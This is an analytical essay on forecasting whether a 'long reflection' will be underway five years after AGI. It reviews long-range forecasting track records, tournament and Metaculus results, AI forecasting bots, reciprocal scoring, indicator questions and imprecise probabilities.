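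The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. A steady 10% chance every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25, but most people who started at 10% or more gave long-range estimates below the compounded figure. Anyone who extends a forecast for the 2030s to the whole century could make the same mistake.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked questions forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, in what they call "a placid period of history". There were only five nuclear successes to predict, and Pakistan and North Korea were each counted twice because they appeared in both years. They also fitted curves to the scores and projected them forward. On these projections, border forecasts become no better than a coin flip shortly after 50 years, while nuclear forecasts still beat a coin flip after 100. The projections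 are little more than guesses, because the curves are based on scores at only three time horizons, all within 25 years.

The questions about nuclear war are perhaps the most instructive for forecasting something unprecedented. In 1997, the proliferation experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no weapon was used, but they would have scored worse if one had been, and a single outcome isn't enough to tell which group had the better estimate. Forecasts of a long reflection will have the same problem. If none is underway five years after AGI, a forecast of 0.1% will score better than one of 5%, even if 5% was the more sensible forecast.

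### The tournament of 2022 and its first results

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger group made forecasts about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could win prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

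Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster expected a fairly advanced AI system in 2060, and the median expert in 2046. The criteria for this system were close to Metaculus's for general AI, except that it had to learn an old Atari game quickly instead of assembling a model car. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the five AI specialists who answered gave 9%.

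The answers depended heavily on the wording. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world about as much. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. An event can't be less likely by a later date, so some of them must have answered inconsistently. The experts made the same mistake, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If people who had just spent months on such questions were inconsistent, a few of the 31 forecasters on the long-reflection question may have been too.

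By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the outcomes with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level of AI performance that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
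| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they also gave each of these four results less than a 50% chance. Mistakes on the four were correlated, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all of them. Forecasting also closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

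The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they don't underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

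Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median was probably a little more accurate than assuming no change but no more accurate than extending the trend.

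Assuming no change means putting the probability of a long reflection close to zero. The tournament is a reason to take that forecast seriously. Assuming no change did well there, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. But AGI could make "no change" a bad rule, and none of the 38 questions tested the rule after a change that large.

The organisers also hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to decide whose views about the century to trust, but forecasters with good short-run scores gave about the same range of answers on long-term risks as those with bad ones. Skilled forecasters disagree about the long run, so appealing to those with the best records won't settle the argument. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so short-run skill may still be useful at long range. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

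### The expert panel of 2026

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

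These dates are far later than the Metaculus community's November 2030. Much of the gap may come from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the long-reflection question used this definition, its five-year mark would very probably fall after its listed closing date.

The panel may still be too cautious about capabilities. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

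ForecastBench, a test run by the institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered its questions in 2024. The panel predicted when AI would beat those superforecasters. The median superforecaster on the panel said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

By July 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The forecast that AI would surpass them in 2030 hasn't failed yet, but it looks several years too late. The superforecasters were the least wrong, whereas in 2022 the experts had been closer on AI progress.

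### How good AI forecasters are

The top system on ForecastBench in July came from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It ranked just above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the first time a publicly identified system had done so. These questions test judgment better than those in the other half of the benchmark, which a program generates from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

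The superforecasters haven't answered new questions since 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions, which it acknowledges is a weakness in the comparison. It planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

Metaculus has tested AI bots against its "Pros", a team of forecasters with excellent records on the site, who answered the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's tests and about 80 outside sources, gives the results for four quarters. A negative score means that the team of the best bots did worse than the Pros.

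| Quarter | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The score is a version of the Peer score, so −20 means that the Pros typically assigned about 22% more probability to the actual outcome. The measured gap did not shrink over the year, but the intervals are too wide to rule out an improvement. In May 2026, the best single model on Metaculus's running leaderboard was about 16 points behind the Pros but close to the community prediction. Extrapolating the trend suggested that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027.

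Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to everyone. A Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in the summer of 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring of 2026. These ranks overstate the bots' skill, because many people skip questions and bots don't. Among participants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54. An AI system has since won a seasonal Cup for the first time. That is a milestone, but each Cup has so few questions that luck matters a lot, and top bots had finished both above and below top humans in earlier Cups.

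Several papers claimed before 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters. They mostly relied on backtesting, in which a model forecasts questions that have already resolved. The answer may be in the model's training data or in an article that a search engine has dated wrongly, and telling the model to ignore the answer doesn't reliably work. In its review, Metaculus distrusts these claims for that reason. ForecastBench avoids the problem by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

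Successful bots use methods familiar from human forecasting. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, 86% of the prize winners combined several forecasts. Of the top 15, 40% said their bots explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. The survey was small and shows only correlations, but the results fit the earlier evidence for starting with a reference class.

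### What short questions can show about long ones

A system can appear on the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first scores come from events at most weeks away. Doing well on such questions requires finding relevant information, keeping up with the news, and not being overconfident. Avoiding overconfidence should help however far away the event is, but keeping up with the news helps much less when the event is a decade away and depends on governments that don't exist yet.

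The 25-year study offers some hope for long-range forecasting, because the nuclear experts did better than others at five years and their accuracy then fell more slowly. But they did better because they understood the causes of proliferation, which stayed much the same for 25 years. A forecaster can do well on monthly questions about AI policy by knowing which bills are close to a vote, but that knowledge will be of no use by 2035.

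An AI system's forecast of a long reflection would therefore deserve about as much trust as a good human generalist's. The system could read everything MacAskill, Ord and their critics have written, and check its arithmetic. But it would learn mostly from the same few sources as the 31 forecasters on Metaculus, so its agreement with them would be little extra evidence that they are right.

### Capabilities, dates and institutions

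Forecasting a long reflection requires judging what AI will be able to do and when, and how institutions will respond. Someone can be good at one of these judgments and bad at another.

Forecasts of AI capabilities are the easiest to check, because benchmarks produce clear answers quickly. Since 2022, forecasts by both superforecasters and experts have mostly been too low. Forecasters can correct for this, but a correction based on mathematics tests may not work for forecasts about a robot assembling a model car.

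Dates are harder to forecast, because a forecaster has to get the pace of progress right and guess which part of a definition will take longest to meet. The median dates for general AI on Metaculus moved by more than two and a half years between October 2025 and October 2026. A shift this large in one year shows that the forecasts were imprecise, though changing them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since forecasts should change with the evidence.

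The border forecasts are the closest thing to a track record on institutions. Forecasters could tell likely changes from unlikely ones, but specialists had no advantage, and accuracy fell noticeably over 25 years. Those forecasters could at least draw on centuries of wars and secessions. Metaculus's AI category includes questions about laws and export bans, but its overall score combines them with questions about benchmarks and hardware, so it doesn't show how well the community forecasts politics. No one has a track record of forecasting how institutions change after AGI, because nothing has yet met the question's standards for AGI.

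Forecasters also can't correct a forecast of a long reflection the way they would correct a forecast of AI capabilities. If AI keeps arriving sooner than people expect, governments will have less time to negotiate, which lowers the chance of a long reflection within five years. But governments may also be more alarmed, which could raise it. Forecasters who underestimated the 2022 mathematics results should probably have made their AGI dates years earlier, but it is unclear whether they should have raised or lowered a 5% forecast of a long reflection.

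## Checking a forecast that may never be scored

Metaculus may annul the long-reflection question, and even a clear answer would be weak evidence about whether 5% was a sensible forecast. Anyone who wants to use the forecast before the question resolves has to look for mistakes in it without knowing the outcome. The easiest way to start is to compare it with the community's answers to other questions about the same future.

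### Other forecasts of the same future

The first five rows of the table come from an October 2026 copy of Metaculus's AGI questions. The rest come from November 2025 copies of two pages by will_aldred, one on philosophical competence and one on AI companies as military powers (2024).

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the world economy | 7.41% | 35 |
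| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% | 28 |
| Mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | 85 |
| Humans are extinct | 1% | 168 |
| A windfall clause has come into effect | 1% | 41 |
| AI philosophical competence is solved | 11% | 44 |
| World War III has happened | 8% | 60 |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | 6% | 70 |
| A long reflection is underway | 5% | 31 |

Growth of 7.4% is more than double the recent world average and would double the economy in just under ten years. China grew faster than that for decades. About a third of American jobs would be gone, but almost nobody would have copied their mind into a computer. The community's estimate in *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (will_aldred, 2024) is 5.18, a middling score if the scale is the usual 0 to 10. These forecasters seem to picture an AGI that replaces many workers and causes an economic boom, but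 doesn't remake the physical world within five years. In that world nobody would be close to settling other stars, so a ban on doing so would sacrifice little, but few governments would see any need for one.

Other Metaculus users seem to picture something much more powerful. A group of 357 expects superintelligence about 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, but this suggests that superintelligence would usually exist well before the five-year mark. It is unclear which of these worlds the 31 forecasters had in mind. The October 2026 growth forecast gives a 25% chance of growth above 11.6%. Someone who thought a long reflection was 11% likely with growth above that rate and 3% likely otherwise would also arrive at 5%.

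The growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with each other too. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* asks when world GDP will first be 25% above its previous record. In early 2025, the median of its 63 forecasters was 3.96 years, presumably after AGI. But in June 2025, the median in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) was 9.45%. If that average covers the five years after AGI and one of those years has 25% growth, the other four would average about 5.9%. One year of very high growth among four fairly ordinary ones is possible, but it would be a strange pattern for growth after AGI.

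Some of these mismatches are noise. Metaculus also asks about world GDP per person, once counting only biological humans and once including digital ones. If digital people can come only from mind uploading, the two figures are identical in about 95% of futures, so the medians should almost match. The medians are $25,700 and $23,800, an 8% gap between groups of 18 and 17 forecasters. The growth forecast also fell from 9.45% to 7.41% between June 2025 and October 2026, while the number of forecasters rose by three. Under the weighting formula for yes-or-no questions, three newcomers would have about 27% of the weight, so the drop needn't mean that many people changed their minds.

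The windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away much of its profits if they become enormous, is a more useful comparison. It takes effect only if a company signs one and then earns enough to trigger it. That is demanding, but it requires far less cooperation than a worldwide halt on irreversible acts, and the community gives it only a 1% chance. If the two groups of forecasters think alike, the 31 forecasters probably read "long reflection" fairly loosely.

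Most pairs of answers can't contradict each other, because neither event includes the other. For example, many views are consistent with giving 11% to philosophically competent AI and 5% to a long reflection. If competent AI makes no difference to whether a long reflection happens, the chance of one is 5% with or without it. If a long reflection happens only with competent AI, its chance given that AI is 5/11, or about 45%. A forecaster who can't say which of these views is closer to their own hasn't thought the 5% through.

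People who give 8% to a world war and 6% to domination by one AI company seem to expect a calmer world than the five-step chain implies, although governments can lock in values too, and life can be chaotic without a war. Someone who gave 0.9 to keeping control, 0.9 to avoiding lock-in and 0.8 to stability would arrive at 5% overall by giving the last two steps a combined chance of only 7.7%. That is near the low end of the chain's own range for those two steps, which is 6% to 16%. The 5% therefore fits a calm world in which governments have little interest in reflecting.

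Different people answered each question, so none of this shows that any individual is inconsistent. Even when the same people answer every question consistently, their medians can be inconsistent. Suppose three forecasters divide 100% between a long reflection being underway, being over, and never having begun. The first enters 2, 2 and 96, the second 2, 30 and 68, and the third 30, 2 and 68. The medians are 2%, 2% and 68%, which add up to 72%. A better test is for one person to answer the whole series and look for contradictions in their own numbers.

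### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters normally earn prizes for being close to the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that doesn't need an outcome. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to search hard for the right answer, the best way to match that team is to do the same. Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, describes the most accurate answer as the stable Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

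Forecasters could also settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can enter 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if they all agree, but they can agree on any of the three numbers. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it gets the same result, then they can win only by entering 500 million.

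A 5% forecast for a long reflection is already on the internet, and two teams that both copied it would match perfectly without doing any forecasting themselves. The organiser could guard against this by requiring written explanations and paying outside judges to rate them, which Karger and colleagues recommend as a defence against low effort.

Their first experiment used questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, which were offered prizes for accuracy under a Brier score, for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

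| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group did about as well as the Brier score group (p = 0.40). When the researchers also counted the high and low ends of each forecast, it did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the participants were trying to match the forecasts of a panel that could expect to be scored within weeks, while two panels forecasting the 2030s would have only each other's forecasts to match.

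The second experiment was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

They also forecast the total number of deaths. The median for 2021 was 110,212, but the United States had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring can't discourage a shared mistake like this, because each prize depends only on the distance between a person's forecast and the other team's median. If everyone is too low by the same amount, that distance and the prizes stay the same. A forecaster who spotted the mistake would lose money by correcting it, unless she expected the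 other team to spot it too.

Two teams that both learned about long reflections from MacAskill, Ord and their critics could easily agree on a wrong number. One way to reduce this risk is to recruit panels likely to make different mistakes. Karger and colleagues describe a variant for China policy in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought will say before forming their own view. For a long reflection, the schools might be diplomats, AI developers, moral philosophers and historians of treaties. Their forecasts might not converge, but at least the disagreement would be visible.

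### Indicator questions that resolve by 2028

Reciprocal scoring can also help people choose better questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes testing how well forecasters predict which questions and explanations other forecasters will find most informative. A useful question about a long reflection would resolve soon, and its chance of resolving Yes would depend on whether a long reflection is coming. Here are three such questions. Each resolves Yes if the event happens by 30 September 2028 and No otherwise.

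> **Joint delay.** The US and Chinese governments publish an agreement to postpone at least one named use of AI for a reason other than safety or military security. **Company delay.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI announces that it is holding back a product it considers safe until an independent public consultation ends. **Assembly with power.** A national government in the G20 gives a citizens' assembly on advanced AI the legal power to delay a government decision.

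All three exclude ordinary safety pauses, which happened several times in 2026 and barely change the forecast. The third requires the power that past citizens' assemblies lacked.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 5%. She thinks the joint delay has a 30% chance of happening in worlds heading for a long reflection and a 6% chance in other worlds. The overall chance of a Yes is 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.06, or 7.2%. By Bayes' rule, her forecast after a Yes should be

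0.05 × 0.30 / 0.072 = 20.8%

After a No, it should be 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.928, or 3.8%. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two questions, again with illustrative numbers.

| Question | Yes, if a long reflection is coming | Yes, otherwise | Forecast after Yes | Forecast after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint delay | 30% | 6% | 20.8% | 3.8% |
| Company delay | 40% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
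| Assembly with power | 15% | 5% | 13.6% | 4.5% |

She should adjust each update for the answers she already has. If the two governments had already agreed to a delay, companies would be more likely to announce their own delays whether or not a long reflection was coming. The chance of a company delay might then be 70% if a long reflection was coming and 50% if it wasn't, and a second Yes would raise her forecast from 20.8% to 26.9%. The original 40% and 20% would have raised it to 34.5%.

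An answer lets her score the 7.2%, but nobody can check whether 30% was right for worlds heading for a long reflection. Still, if she writes 20 such questions, gives them an average chance of 10%, and eight resolve Yes, she will know by 2028 that something is badly wrong with her understanding of politics.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere says in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that short-term proxies bring problems of their own. He likes combining several overlapping questions into an index, since no single question captures a vague concept well, but warns that an index takes more resources and that very similar questions are dull to forecast.

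### Reading the reasons

The person who announced the Metaculus series cited Sempere's essay when asking forecasters for written reasoning. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* reports that grant-makers and policymakers had also told Metaculus they wanted more comments.

The page on philosophical competence had 26 comments from 44 forecasters. The growth question had three from 35, and the question on GDP per biological person had none.

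In a useful comment, the forecaster explains what they counted as a long reflection, what kind of AGI they assumed, what estimate they started from and what would change their forecast. A comment like "Governments never agree on anything" would support 5%, 1% or 0.1% equally well. A forecaster gives readers more information by writing that they started from past treaties, cut the figure because the Law of the Sea took 12 years to come into force, and then raised it because AI could speed up negotiations. A reader who thinks AI will slow negotiations then knows which part of the forecast to change.

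Reasons are especially important if a good record on short questions is a poor guide to skill on long ones, as Sempere suspects. Forecasters can't practise on questions that take decades to resolve. They may also have learned habits that work over months but fail over decades, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years to happen on average. Until it happens, people who said about 0% have a better record than those who said 2%. There is a 67% chance that it won't have happened after 20 years, so the worse forecasters would probably still have the better record then.

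The choice of forecasters also affects the forecast. Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, expected more radical change from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament did. Both groups had skilled people, so a funder could get a higher or lower number just by choosing which group to ask.

Sempere worries most that the truth may be a possibility nobody has considered. People can use Bayes' rule to divide their belief among hypotheses, but not to come up with a missing one. He points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of AI for years, failed to predict the rise of large language models. Forecasters may similarly be imagining a long reflection as treaties and commissions when it will resemble neither, if it happens at all.

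He still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways of making sense of AI's future, and that scenario planning might be worse. He quotes Dan Luu's review of old predictions, which found that the more accurate predictors knew their subject in depth and learned from past mistakes, while people who applied one big idea to everything did badly. This finding is useful for judging comments on a long reflection, where it is tempting to rely on one big idea such as "AI changes everything" or "politics never changes".

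### One number or a range

A forecaster who has made all these checks may still have no reason to prefer 5% to 4% or 7%. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that people in this position should represent their belief by the set of all probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, instead of choosing one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes Isaac Levi, who similarly thought that giving an exact number on poor evidence could be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

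The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has an exact probability, and the person's belief is the opinion of the whole committee. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people often do think this way. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both choices do fit a person who puts the chance of red at exactly one-third and the chance of blue somewhere between zero and two-thirds, and who prefers bets with known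 odds.

Defenders of exact probabilities can point to well-understood rules for how these probabilities should fit together, change with evidence and influence preferences (Carr 2019). An exact probability also needn't express false confidence. If two people both say 5%, one after a year of research and the other after a minute's thought, a new argument will move the second person more.

Ranges also make scoring harder. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Under any scoring rule, people would sometimes have no reason to report their own range rather than a different one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Joyce can't both use ranges and hold that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy. The scoring problem matters less in practice for a question that nobody may ever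 score.

Elga's objection is about action. Suppose a trader puts the probability of a long reflection between 1% and 10% and cares only about her expected winnings. Someone offers her two bets in quick succession.

| Bet | Long reflection | No long reflection | Average at 1% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | wins $105 | loses $5 | −$3.90 | +$6.00 |
| Second | loses $100 | wins $10 | +$8.90 | −$1.00 |
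| Both | wins $5 | wins $5 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so many theories of ranges would allow her to refuse both. But taking both guarantees her $5, so refusing both is irrational. Anyone with an exact probability takes at least one of them. Below 4.5% only the second bet is worth taking, above 9.1% only the first is, and in between both are.

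A defender might reply that she should treat the two bets as one plan. Elga answers that her decision about the second bet shouldn't depend on what she did with the first, because the second bet offers the same gains and losses either way. This seems a strong objection to using a range as the only guide to action, but a weaker one to reporting a range, because she can publish the range and still pick a number inside it when she has to decide.

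A range also has to exclude some probabilities. A committee whose members started from every probability between 0 and 1 would never learn anything, because whatever the evidence, some members would have started low enough to stay near 0 and others high enough to stay near 1. But the ends of a narrower range can be as arbitrary as a single number, since nobody has a good reason to stop at exactly 1% rather than 0.8%. Lyon (2017) treats such beliefs as vague, in the way that "tall" is vague, and presents evidence that this can help make combined forecasts more accurate.

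### Reporting a range

Giving both a number and a range avoids most of these problems. Someone who accepted the community's 5% might report their forecast as follows.

> There is a 5% chance that a long reflection in MacAskill's 2018 sense will be underway five years after AGI, assuming humanity survives. Estimates from 1% to 10% are defensible. The low end uses the lower numbers in a chain of five steps, and the high end starts from Laplace's rule and ten past upheavals. If the United States and China agree by 30 September 2028 to delay a use of AI for reasons other than safety or military security, the estimate will rise to about 21%, with a range of 5% to 36%. If they don't, it will fall to about 4%, with a range of 1% to 8%.

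The 1% to 10% range shows how far the forecast moves when the forecaster changes assumptions that the evidence can't settle. It is not a confidence interval, so it doesn't mean that some true probability has a 90% or 95% chance of lying inside it.

The range is most useful when every number in it leads to the same decision. Suppose a foundation is considering a grant to draft rules for a long reflection, and the grant is worth making if the probability is above 0.5%. The foundation can make the grant without settling whether the probability is closer to 1% or 10%. If the grant is worth making only above 3%, it passes at the 5% estimate but fails at the low end of the range, and it may be worth paying for more research first.

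New evidence can widen the range. In the example, a Yes on the joint delay widens it from 9 percentage points to 31, because every estimate rises, but the higher ones rise more. The range narrows when someone finds a good reason to drop one of the assumptions behind it. A historian might show that most of the ten upheavals were nothing like AGI, or officials might explain in interviews why they would never sign such a treaty. If the resolution criteria turned out to require only an advisory commission, the forecaster would have to replace the range altogether.
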